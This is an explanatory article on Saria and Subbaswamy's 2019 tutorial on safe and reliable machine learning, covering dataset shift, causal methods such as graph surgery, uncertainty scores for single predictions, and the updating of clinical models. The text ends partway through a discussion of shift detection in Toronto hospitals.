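# Suchi Saria and Adarsh Subbaswamy's 2019 tutorial "Safe and Reliable Machine Learning"

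## What the 2019 tutorial said about how machine learning fails

"Safe and Reliable Machine Learning" is a tutorial on why machine learning systems fail in use and how engineers can guard against these failures. Suchi Saria and Adarsh Subbaswamy of Johns Hopkins University gave it in Atlanta on 29 January 2019, at the ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, then known as FAT* and now as FAccT. Saria researches diagnostic and treatment planning tools, and one of the tutorial's main examples comes from hospitals.

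The surviving documents differ in title, date and emphasis. ACM FAccT's conference programme lists a ninety-minute session called "Reasoning About (Subtle) Biases in Data to Improve the Reliability of Decision Support Tools". Saria and Subbaswamy used the tutorial's now familiar title in a short written overview, which they posted on 15 April 2019 with a footer that says February. The slides carry the date of the talk. Saria also gave a talk with nearly the same name, *Safe and Reliable Machine Learning* (2019), at a workshop on debugging models. The programme's title fits the abstract in ACM FAccT's *Implications and Translation Tutorials*, which is mainly about training data that misrepresents the place where a model will work. The overview makes a broader engineering argument.

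The systems in question learn from examples. In supervised learning, a developer collects cases with known answers, such as chest X-rays with a diagnosis attached, and a program searches for a function *h* that turns an input *x* into a good guess at the answer *y*. A loss function *L* scores the gap between guess and answer. The program looks for the *h* with the smallest average loss over the *m* training cases:

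$$\text{average loss of } h = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + L(h(x_2), y_2) + \cdots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}$$

The developer, though, wants a small expected loss on future cases. The average loss on the training data is a reasonable estimate of that only if past and future cases come from the same probability distribution. Developers usually check a model on test cases they held back from training, but if those cases come from the same pool as the training data, the check relies on the same assumption.

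Dataset shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is used on. In their abstract, Saria and Subbaswamy named several causes. The way the data were collected may favour some cases over others, or the new site may have different patients or policies. The tool itself can also cause the shift. For example, if doctors give early treatment to every patient whom a tool flags as high-risk, later records will show flagged patients doing well, and a model retrained on those records could learn to associate the warning signs with low risk.

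### Three principles from reliability engineering

Saria and Subbaswamy complained that machine learning had no general framework for reasoning about failure. People who design bridges or nuclear plants have one. They work out in advance how a structure might fail, inspect it while it is in service, and repair it.

The comparison was not new. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, had already set machine learning beside power plants and highways, and the organisers of a 2016 workshop, NIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, wanted to strengthen reliability engineering for learning systems. What the tutorial offered was a simple scheme for organising the work, in three principles:

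- **Prevention.** Find the likely causes of failure before deployment and design against them. For dataset shift, the speakers favoured using causal knowledge in advance over waiting for data from the new site.
- **Identification and monitoring.** Notice when the system is failing, if possible at the level of a single prediction.
- **Maintenance.** Repair or update the system once its performance slips.

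The tutorial's scheme follows the life of a system, whereas Varshney and Alemzadeh had sorted the possible safeguards by type: inherently safe design (filling an airship with something other than hydrogen), safety reserves (building for more than the expected load), "safe fail" (an electrical fuse) and procedural safeguards (audits and posted warnings). Much of this fits under the tutorial's headings. Leaving out features with no causal link to the outcome is prevention, and a model that declines to predict and calls for a human depends on identification. But the tutorial has no heading for containing the damage of a failure that nobody prevented, which matters when the question turns from reliability to safety.

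### Four sources of failure

The tutorial lists four sources of failure: bad or inadequate data, shifts in environment, errors in the model, and poor reporting. These roughly follow the order of a project, in which a team gathers data, considers where the system will work, fits a model, and hands it over with some description of what it does.

Saria and Subbaswamy illustrated inadequate data with an audit of commercial software that labels faces as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that two existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%). They therefore assembled their own from official photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and graded skin type on a six-point scale that dermatologists use. In April and May 2017 they tested products from Microsoft, the Chinese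 company Face++ and IBM on these photographs. Overall error rates were 6.3% for Microsoft, 10.0% for Face++ and 12.1% for IBM. For darker-skinned women the rates were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%, respectively, and for lighter-skinned men none exceeded 0.8%.

To check whether poor photographs could explain the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African pictures, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker faces. The pattern held, and every one of Microsoft's errors on those pictures was on a darker-skinned woman. However, the audit is only indirect evidence about training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested under-representation in training as a possible cause of the disparity, which is plausible, but they could not check it because none of the companies disclosed what data they had used.

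The tutorial's discussion of shifts in environment drew on a study of pneumonia detection. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from an Indiana University network. They trained three versions of an image-recognition network, one on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both. They then tested each version on held-back images from its own source and on images from elsewhere. The scores below are AUCs, which give the chance that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

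| Training data | Score on the same source | Score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The tutorial used the study to illustrate how models fail at new hospitals, but performance fell significantly in only three of the five comparisons. Both single-source models did about as well in Indiana as at their original hospitals, though Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so a real drop could have gone undetected.

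The joint model had the highest of the three Indiana scores, 0.815, even though its fall from 0.931 looks like the largest failure in the table. The 0.931, from the pooled test, is the strange figure, since the same model scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, about the same as the single-source models. It did better on the pooled test because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at NIH (1.2%), so anyone who could tell the hospitals apart could rank patients well without looking at their lungs. Zech and colleagues found that sorting the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

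When the researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital without it.

The researchers also tested this mechanism by experiment. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changing only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the rates were equal, the model scored almost the same on internal tests (0.739) as in Indiana (0.732). When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The shortcut raised the score a developer would normally rely on. This failure also doesn't fit neatly into one of the tutorial's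 categories, because it showed up in a new environment but began in how the researchers had pooled the training data.

The next source of failure is errors in the model. One is misspecification, where the chosen family of models cannot express the true relationship, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. More data will not fix this. Another is treating dependent data as independent, as standard training methods do. Ten X-rays of one patient carry less information than ten X-rays of different patients, and if one patient's X-rays are in both the training and test sets, the test becomes too easy. Zech and colleagues avoided this overlap with X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai by assigning all of a patient's images to either training or testing.

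The overview's other example is adversarial input, which someone has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. The X-ray problem differs because nobody was trying to fool the pneumonia detector.

Poor reporting leads to failure when someone uses a sound model for a job it cannot do and had no way of knowing that. It is unusual on the list because a missing document does not itself make a prediction wrong. The tutorial pointed to two proposed remedies. One came from *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), who borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics and test results. Their datasheet is a list of questions for a dataset's creators, including why it exists, what it contains, how the data were collected, what it should be used for and who will maintain it. They did not want the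 answers automated, because much of the benefit comes from making the creators think. They also did not offer a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at the same conference the day after the tutorial, proposed a matching record for trained models. A model card is one or two pages long and lists the model's intended and out-of-scope uses. It also breaks down the test results by group (including combinations such as age and race), instrument and environment. A card for the joint pneumonia model would have shown 0.805 and 0.733 next to the 0.931, and a careful reader would have asked why the model scored so much higher on the combined test data than on either part.

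Saria and Subbaswamy also wanted developers to document reliability guarantees. Such a guarantee would have to go beyond test scores, which measure performance on certain data, and state which changes in environment the model can withstand and under what assumptions.

Practice has not yet reached that point. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations for each of the two proposals and wide use of model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It also cites studies that found such records inconsistent and incomplete. An audit of four dataset repositories, *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), found that 62% of datasets came with recommended uses, but only 2% came with a description of uses to avoid, the information that bears most directly on failure.

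### What "reliable" covers

The overview centres on reliability, meaning that a system consistently behaves as specified, without failure and within stated limits of performance. Saria and Subbaswamy preferred the term to "robustness", which has a narrower meaning in machine learning. The lecture slides for Carnegie Mellon University's 2023 course *Machine Learning in Production* define a prediction *f(x)* as robust if it stays the same for every input *x′* within some small distance *ε* of *x*. This property is useful against tampering or sensor noise, but moving to a new hospital is not a small change to one X-ray, and a model whose predictions are stable around each image can still have learned to recognise the hospital. Reliability also includes monitoring and repair, which a property of single predictions does not cover.

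Saria and Subbaswamy also treated reliability as separate from fairness, privacy and transparency. One reason for separating it from fairness, according to their conference abstract, is that work on fairness usually starts from attributes named in advance, such as race or gender, while the features that bias a dataset can be much harder to detect. A technician's metal token, for example, would not be on a list of protected attributes. But reliability and fairness still overlap, since the tutorial's own example of inadequate data is an audit of performance by gender and skin type.

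A system can be reliable in this sense without being safe. If a buyer of the face-labelling products had required at least 85% accuracy on the parliamentarians, all three would have passed, with 93.7%, 90.0% and 87.9%, even though two of them mislabelled about a third of the darker-skinned women. If the buyer had instead required an error rate of no more than 5% for every group, the same three products would have failed.

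Carnegie Mellon University students learn a basic distinction between reliability, which is the absence of defects, and safety, which is the prevention of accidents and harm. Engineers can make a safe system from unreliable parts by adding backups and safeguards, but a system made of reliable parts can still be dangerous. The slides give the example of a stronger gas tank, which causes more severe damage when an accident happens. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system in its surroundings, so it makes little sense to call a model safe on its own, and a model's accuracy is mostly a matter of reliability. Kaestner and Vasilescu (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, still had students treat models as unreliable components and plan for the models' mistakes.

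Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety as minimising both the risk and the uncertainty of outcomes bad enough to count as harmful. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known, and uncertainty covers cases where they are unknown. Somebody has to decide which outcomes are that bad, and an ordinary loss function does not include that decision because it measures only the distance between a guess and the right answer. Saria and Subbaswamy's 2019 tutorial took the specification as given, whereas *Safe Machine Learning*, presented at ICML the same year, treated specification as a research area in its own right, covering systems that misbehave because their stated objective is only a substitute for the desired one.

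Within that limit, an engineer can use the tutorial's definition to ask whether a pneumonia detector will keep to its stated error rate at the next hospital, and what should happen if it does not. Whoever writes the specification must still choose which groups get their own error limit and which mistakes matter most. An example from Zech and colleagues shows how much those choices can matter. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube as treatment, so a model might learn to detect the tube instead. Since hospitals everywhere treat the condition this way, such a model could score well at every site and satisfy a specification based on accuracy on past X-rays. But in an emergency department, it could miss patients who have a collapsed lung and no tube yet.

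## Preventing failures from dataset shift: the methods of 2018 and 2019

The tutorial distinguished between reactive and proactive methods of preventing failures. Reactive methods correct for dataset shift using data from the target environment, where the model will be used. Proactive methods guard against the shifts that developers expect, before they have any target data. The tutorial favoured causal methods, which are one kind of proactive method.

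The standard reactive method is to reweight the training data. In an invented example, 80% of the training patients are young and 20% are old, while the target hospital has equal numbers of each. If *p(x)* is a group's share of the training data and *q(x)* is its share at the target hospital, each training patient in that group gets the weight *q(x)/p(x)*. Each young patient counts for 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each old patient for 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A model that errs on 5% of young patients and 20% of old patients has an average error of 8% on the raw training data and 12.5% on the weighted data, which matches the error the target hospital would see. Training on the weighted data therefore pushes the model to do better on old patients. The developer needs only the target patients' ages, not their diagnoses.

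Reweighting works if patients with the same features face the same risk in both places, and if the training data include every kind of patient that the target has. It also requires *q(x)*, but as Saria and Subbaswamy pointed out, developers usually can't collect data from every place where a model might be used, and the target may be unspecified or may not exist yet. Even the same hospital becomes a new environment if its policy changes next year.

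### Protection against shifts of limited size

Some proactive methods use no causal knowledge. Bounded robustness, for example, means choosing the predictor *f* with the smallest worst-case loss over all distributions *Q* that lie within some distance *ρ* of the training distribution *P*:

$$\min_f \; \max_{Q:\, d(Q,P)\le \rho} \; E_Q[L(f(x),y)]$$

The developer has to choose *ρ*. If the chosen value allows the share of old patients to rise from 20% to 30%, the guarantee covers a hospital with 28% old patients but not one with 50%. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019) considered this inadequate for safety-critical uses, where the developer may not know how different the next site will be. They wanted predictors that could withstand shifts of any size in the parts of the system the developer had marked as changeable.

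Another option is to gather data from many environments and have an algorithm search for a predictor that works in all of them. This takes no medical expertise. But Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, noted that the developer can't say which shifts the model is safe against. For example, a model trained on data from twenty hospitals might still fail on images from a new brand of X-ray scanner.

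### Counterfactual normalization

In *Counterfactual Normalization*, Subbaswamy and Saria (2018) started from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Their example is a screening tool for meningitis. Meningitis can lower blood pressure, and so can beta blockers. Smoking raises the risk of meningitis and also causes heart disease, for which doctors prescribe beta blockers. The hospital's records include prescriptions and blood pressure but not smoking.

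A model trained on these records will learn that people on beta blockers have meningitis more often. The association is real, but it runs through smoking and local prescribing habits, so it may be weaker or absent at another hospital. Subbaswamy and Saria called such a route through the graph an unstable path.

Their method first removes every variable that an unstable path connects to the diagnosis. In this example, it removes beta blockers and then must remove blood pressure, because blood pressure depends on the drug and so carries information about who takes it. This leaves the model with no features.

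The developer then adds back an adjusted version of blood pressure. To compute it, the developer fits an equation for blood pressure on the training data, estimates the drug's effect, and subtracts that effect from the reading. If the drug lowers pressure by 15 points, a treated patient with a reading of 95 gets an adjusted value of 110, which is an estimate of what the patient's blood pressure would have been without the drug. The adjusted value still reflects meningitis but no longer depends on prescribing habits.

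The subtraction is correct only if the effects are additive. If beta blockers lower blood pressure more in people with meningitis than in others, the adjusted value is wrong. In a simulation, Subbaswamy and Saria added increasing amounts of random error to the adjusted values. With enough error, their model did worse at the new hospital than one that kept the unstable variables.

They also tested the method on hospital records of 27,633 patients, 388 of whom had sepsis that disrupted blood clotting. The model used a clotting measurement, five kinds of treatment, seven chronic conditions and age. The researchers set aside a third of the patients as an unbiased test set. To create a shift, they removed each treated patient without sepsis from the remaining data with 90% probability. This made treatment a much stronger sign of sepsis in the training data than in the hospital. They repeated the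 procedure 100 times.

The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most of the sick patients with few false alarms. A model that guesses at random scores about the same as the share of patients who are sick, which is 2% in the biased data and 1.4% in the unbiased data.

| Model | Biased test data | Unbiased test data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.45 | 0.24 |
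| Counterfactual normalization | 0.38 | 0.30 |

A developer who had only the biased data would have picked the ordinary model, which was worse for the actual hospital. However, the test favored the method, because all the patients came from one institution and the researchers had created the same shift that they had marked as a danger in their graph. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the method would do at a second hospital, where unforeseen things also change.

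### Graph surgery

The 2019 method, graph surgery, drops the assumption that effects are additive. Subbaswamy and colleagues explained it with a model that diagnoses lung cancer (*T*) from chest pain (*C*) and aspirin use (*A*). Lung cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking (*K*), which the records omit, raises the risk of lung cancer, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease. The effects of cancer and aspirin on pain should be the same everywhere, but prescribing policy differs between hospitals.

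A selection diagram records these judgements. It is a causal graph with extra square nodes, each pointing at a variable whose mechanism may differ between environments. Here there is one square node, *S*, and it points at aspirin:

$$S \rightarrow A \leftarrow K \rightarrow T \rightarrow C \leftarrow A$$

A predictor is stable if it does not depend on *S*. The obvious way to get one is to choose a subset of the features that has this property, but in this example the only stable choice is to use no features and give everyone the average risk. A model that uses aspirin is unstable because what aspirin use implies about smoking, and hence about cancer, depends on the hospital's policy. At a hospital that gives aspirin mainly to smokers, an aspirin user is probably a smoker. A model that uses chest pain alone is also unstable, because pain depends partly on aspirin.

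Graph surgery instead removes the changeable mechanism. The graph implies that the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable:

$$P(K)\,P(T\mid K)\,P(A\mid K)\,P(C\mid T,A)$$

The factor *P(A | K)* is the prescribing policy. Deleting it gives the distribution for an imaginary hospital that assigns aspirin without regard to smoking, which statisticians write as *do(A)*. Summing over the unrecorded *K* then leaves

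$$P(T\mid C, do(A)) \;\propto\; P(T)\,P(C\mid T,A)$$

where "∝" means that one still has to rescale the results so that the probabilities of cancer and no cancer add up to 1. The developer can estimate both remaining factors from the training records, with any kind of model, even though the records omit smoking.

Some invented numbers show what this achieves. Let 30% of patients smoke, and let 20% of smokers and 2% of others have lung cancer, which makes 7.4% overall. Among aspirin users, 40% of those with cancer and 10% of those without it have chest pain. The training hospital gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 10% of others. A second hospital gives it to 10% of smokers and 40% of others. For an aspirin user with chest pain, surgery gives

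$$\frac{0.074 \times 0.4}{0.074 \times 0.4 + 0.926 \times 0.1} \approx 0.24$$

| Risk of cancer for an aspirin user with chest pain | Training hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 43% | 13% |
| Ordinary model | 43% | 43% |
| Stable subset of features (none) | 7% | 7% |
| Graph surgery | 24% | 24% |

The true risk differs so much because 84% of these patients smoke at the training hospital and only 14% at the second. Reweighting by aspirin and pain would not have corrected this, since patients with identical features have different risks at the two hospitals. A check on aspirin use would not have detected the problem either, because 31% of patients take it at both hospitals.

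A stable estimate can still be inaccurate. Surgery's estimate is 24% at both hospitals, which is about 19 percentage points too low at the first and 11 too high at the second. The ordinary model is exactly right at the first and 30 points too high at the second. Surgery's estimate would be correct only where aspirin use is unrelated to smoking. The better remedy is to record smoking. A model that used it could estimate the risk as 50% for a smoker and about 8% for a non-smoker, and would be right at both hospitals.

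Surgery can also handle shifts in the mechanism behind the diagnosis, where no subset of features is stable. It deletes the factor for *T* as well and keeps only *P(C | T, A)*. In the invented example, this raises the estimate to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. Few doctors would want this prediction, even though it is stable, because it ignores how rare lung cancer is.

### What the theorems guarantee

The developer supplies the selection diagram, and the algorithm tries every subset of the unchanging features. For each subset, it checks whether the developer could calculate the distribution after surgery from ordinary training data. Hidden variables sometimes make this impossible. Among the candidates that pass, the algorithm returns the one with the lowest loss on held-out data from the training environment.

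Subbaswamy and colleagues proved that this procedure is sound, meaning that any predictor it returns is stable, and complete, meaning that if it returns nothing, no stable predictor of this kind exists. They also proved that surgery succeeds whenever choosing a subset of features does, and in some cases where that fails. These proofs assume that the diagram is right, so they don't guarantee stability if a developer forgets to mark a mechanism that later changes.

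The search is slow because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. In 2023, Lee, Rahman and Kocaoglu presented a faster algorithm in *Finding Invariant Predictors Efficiently via Causal Structure*, with a running time that grows only polynomially. Given a correct graph, it finds at least one surgery predictor whenever one exists.

For continuous variables and squared error, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria proved that surgery has the lowest possible worst-case error if the distribution after surgery either equals an ordinary conditional distribution on some subset of the features or does not depend on the values of the changeable variables. The aspirin example satisfies neither condition, because the formula still contains *A*. They also present a theorem that surgery is optimal among all stable predictors, but the proof relies on the search having picked the best candidate, and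 the search compares candidates by their loss in the training environment, not their worst-case loss.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* that a predictor that uses all the stable information can have a larger worst-case error than one that uses none. In another invented example, 10% of people have a disease, and hospitals use either a worthless test or a good one, which is positive for 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. The choice of test is the mechanism that can change. Predicting a 10% risk for everyone gives a mean squared error of 0.090 at any hospital. Surgery uses the test results, raising the predicted risk to 50% after a positive result on the good test and lowering it to about 1% after a negative one. If a hospital gives the worthless test to all the sick patients and the good one to all the healthy, Surgery still predicts 10%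 for the sick but predicts 50% for some of the healthy, and the error rises to 0.104.

Liu and colleagues therefore chose among stable predictors by estimating each one's worst-case error. They tested this on data from people at various stages of Alzheimer's disease, predicting a score for everyday functioning and treating age groups as environments. The highest mean squared error in any unseen age group was 1.399 for an ordinary model, 1.069 for surgery and 0.890 for their method. Surgery came second of the ten methods they compared, but it chose features by their loss on the held-out data, and subsets with a lower loss tended to have a higher worst-case error. In the 2022 journal version of their framework paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues similarly reported that predictors based on interventions, as surgery's are, generally do not achieve the lowest worst-case error.

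### Surgery in simulations and on bicycle rentals

In the first of the 2019 experiments, Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated data from the aspirin graph and varied how strongly smoking affected aspirin use. Ordinary regression had the lowest error near the training environments, but its error grew quickly further away, while surgery's stayed roughly flat. The range of tests favoured surgery, though, because nearly all the test environments were far more extreme than anything in training. The researchers drew the training values from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and spread the test values evenly between −100 and 100.

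They then used 17,379 hourly records from a bicycle-sharing scheme to predict rentals from the weather. They trained on three seasons of a year and tested on the remaining one, which gave eight test cases over two years. Nobody knows the true causal graph, so they proposed one in which the seasons alter the mechanisms behind temperature, humidity and wind. They also tested anchor regression, a method that protects against shifts of limited size. The figures are mean squared errors.

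| Test season | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Graph surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 39.5 |
| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 44.4 |

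Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight cases and was clearly worse than ordinary regression in two. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria wrote that it tended to win when ordinary regression did badly, in seasons 3 and 4 of each year, and they attributed this to its stability. That holds for three of those four cases, but not for season 3 of the second year, when ordinary regression had its highest error, 47.7, and surgery's was 54.8. This is the most important row in the table because surgery is meant to limit worst-case error. Anchor regression never did worse than ordinary regression, which suggests that the shifts between seasons were modest enough for limited protection to suffice. The proposed graph may also have been wrong.

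### The price of stability

In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, an early version of their framework paper, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) examined what a developer gives up for stability. They showed that stable predictors all work by disabling the arrows in the graph that may change, and that methods differ in how much else they remove. Choosing a subset of features is the crudest method. Surgery cuts every arrow into a changeable variable, including any harmless ones. Counterfactual adjustment can cut a single arrow, so it keeps the most information, but it needs stronger assumptions about the form of the equations.

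Any of these cuts can discard information that would have helped in an environment like the training one. To measure the effect, Subbaswamy and colleagues returned to the bicycle data, training on one season at a time and testing on the other three. They compared a full model, which used all the weather variables, with a stable one that used only humidity and wind speed. The full model had a lower average error in the test seasons, 51 compared with 58, but its errors spread over a range of 105, compared with 35 for the stable model.

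Which model is better depends on how large a shift the developer expects and how much harm a bad failure would do. In a simulation with a single changeable arrow, Subbaswamy and colleagues drew possible target environments from a bell curve around the training environment and gradually widened the curve. The unstable model did better on average than the stable one until the standard deviation reached about 3.1 (the arrow's strength in training was 5), but its worst case was worse at every width. They also proposed a compromise in which the developer starts with the stable model and adds unstable features back as long as they lower the expected error over the environments that seem likely. While the curve was narrow, this compromise had the same poor worst case as the unstable model.

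## Monitoring and updating deployed models, 2019 to 2026

Graph surgery protects a model only against changes that its developer marked on the graph. For other changes, the tutorial relied on its second principle, monitoring. Saria and Subbaswamy wanted deployed systems to check each prediction and reject those that look unreliable. They called this assessing pointwise reliability, meaning whether a user can trust a particular prediction, whatever the model's average accuracy.

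They proposed two criteria. Under the density principle, the training data must include cases similar to the new one. Under the local fit principle, the model must have been accurate on those similar cases. A sepsis model trained only on adults fails the density criterion for a newborn. It fails the local fit criterion for a pregnant woman if the training records included many pregnant women but the model often misjudged them. Both criteria depend on what counts as "similar", and the methods differ most in how they define it.

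### Scoring single predictions

In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018), Jiang, Kim and colleagues proposed a simple trust score for models that sort cases into classes. After discarding outliers from the training data, they divide the new case's distance from the nearest other class by its distance from the predicted class. If a model predicts pneumonia for an X-ray that is 2 units from the pneumonia cases and 6 from the healthy ones, the trust score is 3. A score below 1 is a warning, because another class is closer than the predicted one.

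On five small benchmark datasets, the trust score separated right predictions from wrong ones better than the models' own confidence did. On image datasets it added little or nothing, which is discouraging for a tool that reads X-rays. The score also applies the density principle only loosely. An X-ray 4 units from the pneumonia cases and 12 from the healthy ones would also score 3, despite being twice as far from anything in the training data.

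*Can You Trust This Prediction?* (Schulam and Saria, 2019) presents a different audit for trained models. The method, resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), estimates how much a prediction would change if the model had learned from a slightly different dataset.

The usual way to find out is the bootstrap. A statistician draws *n* cases at random from the *n* training cases, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all. The statistician then retrains the model on this new dataset, records its prediction, and repeats the process many times. The spread of the predictions measures the uncertainty. Since this requires training many models, RUE approximates the retrained parameters instead:

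$$\theta^* \approx \hat{\theta} - H^{-1}L(w^* - w_0)$$

- *θ̂* is the list of the model's *d* parameters after ordinary training, and *θ\** is the estimate of what they would be after retraining.
- *w\** lists how often each training case appears in the resampled dataset, and *w₀* is a list of *n* ones, because each case appears once in the original.
- *L* is a table with *d* rows and *n* columns. Column *i* is the gradient of the loss on case *i*, which gives the rate at which that loss would rise as each parameter increased.
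- *H* is the Hessian, a *d*-by-*d* table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the parameters move. *H⁻¹* is its inverse. Where the curve is steep, the data pin the parameters down firmly, and resampling moves them little.

Suppose three patients stayed in hospital for 2, 4 and 9 days, and a model with one parameter predicts the mean, 5 days, for everyone. If the loss is half the squared error, the three gradients are 3, 1 and −4, and *H* is 3. If a resample leaves out the first patient and includes the third twice, *w\* − w₀* is (−1, 0, 1). The formula gives 5 − (−7)/3 = 7.33 days, which is exactly the mean of 4, 9 and 9. For a neural network the result is only approximate, because the loss has a more complicated shape.

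Schulam and Saria showed that, with many training cases and common loss functions, the variance of the prediction for a new case *x* is roughly

$$\sigma^2(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2\,k(x,x_i), \qquad k(x,x_i)=\left[\nabla f(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla f(x_i)\right]^2$$

Here *rᵢ* is the model's error on training case *i*, and *∇f(x)* lists how sensitive the prediction for *x* is to each parameter. The term *k* measures similarity and is large when two predictions depend on the same parameters and the data leave those parameters uncertain. In the hospital example, *k* is 1/9 for every pair of patients, so the variance is (9 + 1 + 16)/9, or about 2.9, and the standard deviation is 1.7 days.

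The formula combines the two principles, local fit and density. The score rises when the model makes large errors on similar training cases. It falls when a prediction depends on parameters that the data determine well, which Schulam and Saria treated as a stand-in for density. Similarity depends on the model, so two patients with very different records can count as similar if the model handles them in the same way.

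### How well the uncertainty score worked

Schulam and Saria tested RUE on eight standard datasets, with tasks such as predicting house prices and concrete strength. They trained a small neural network with 50 hidden units on 20 random splits of each dataset, and checked whether RUE's score could identify predictions that missed the true value by more than a given tolerance. They compared RUE with three alternatives: the Laplace approximation, which uses the curvature of the loss but ignores training errors; a density estimate, which measures only how common similar inputs are; and "Bootstrap SGD", which takes a single training step on each resample.

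RUE was the best of the four on most datasets and at most tolerances. It consistently worked well on the energy efficiency data, but on the power plant data no method reached an AUC of 0.56, which is barely better than guessing.

They also turned the scores into full probability forecasts and compared these with published results for methods that estimate uncertainty during training. The strongest was deep ensembles, which trains several networks and combines their predictions. The table gives negative log likelihoods, which are lower, and better, when a forecast assigns more probability to the true value.

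| Dataset | Deep ensembles | RUE | Bootstrap SGD | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 2.39 | 2.54 | 2.55 | 4.12 |
| Concrete | 3.05 | 3.36 | 3.40 | 4.09 |
| Energy | 1.40 | 2.27 | 2.32 | 3.66 |
| Robot arm | −1.19 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 0.11 |
| Naval propulsion | −4.17 | −3.33 | −3.01 | −2.74 |
| Power plant | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 4.51 |
| Wine | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.47 |
| Yacht | 1.18 | 3.02 | 2.99 | 3.88 |

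Deep ensembles did better on all eight datasets, and RUE's lead over Bootstrap SGD was mostly tiny. The comparison with deep ensembles may be unfair to RUE, though, because Schulam and Saria copied those figures from an earlier paper and limited their own training sets to about 600 cases on the four larger datasets. RUE's practical advantage is that a hospital can apply it to a model someone else has trained, if it has the model's code and training data.

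The Hessian is hard to store for large models because it has a trillion entries when the model has a million parameters. Schulam and Saria suggested ways to avoid storing it but did not test them. The variance formula is also a problem for large networks, which often fit their training data almost perfectly. If every *rᵢ* is zero, the score is zero for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data.

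A more basic limit is that RUE resamples only the training data. In the aspirin example, if the training hospital had many aspirin users with chest pain, every resample would put their risk of cancer at about 43%, and the score would indicate high confidence. It would indicate the same confidence at the second hospital, where the true risk is 13%. RUE can show that a prediction depends on which patients happened to be in the records, but not that it depends on which hospital the records came from.

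### Deciding when to update

To find errors like this one, a hospital has to compare predictions with what happened to patients. It then has to address the errors it finds. Saria and Subbaswamy called this third stage, maintenance, "largely open". They asked how to tell when a model needs an update, and how to update it without making it forget what it had learned or creating feedback loops.

Otokiti, Ozoude and colleagues (2023), in *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, described a range of updates. The smallest adjusts the model's baseline to a new rate of disease without changing the effect of any risk factor. Larger ones rescale the risk factors, add new ones, or refit the whole model. The usual advice is to change nothing when there are few new patients, and to adjust only the baseline when little time has passed since the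 last update.

Outcomes arrive late, however, so researchers have looked for warning signs that don't require them. The most detailed recent test is Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues' *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), which used the records of 143,049 patients in general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals, from 2010 to August 2020. Every 24 hours, their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. A separate detector compared the model's outputs for new patients with its outputs for earlier ones, and raised an alarm if the two sets seemed to come from different distributions.

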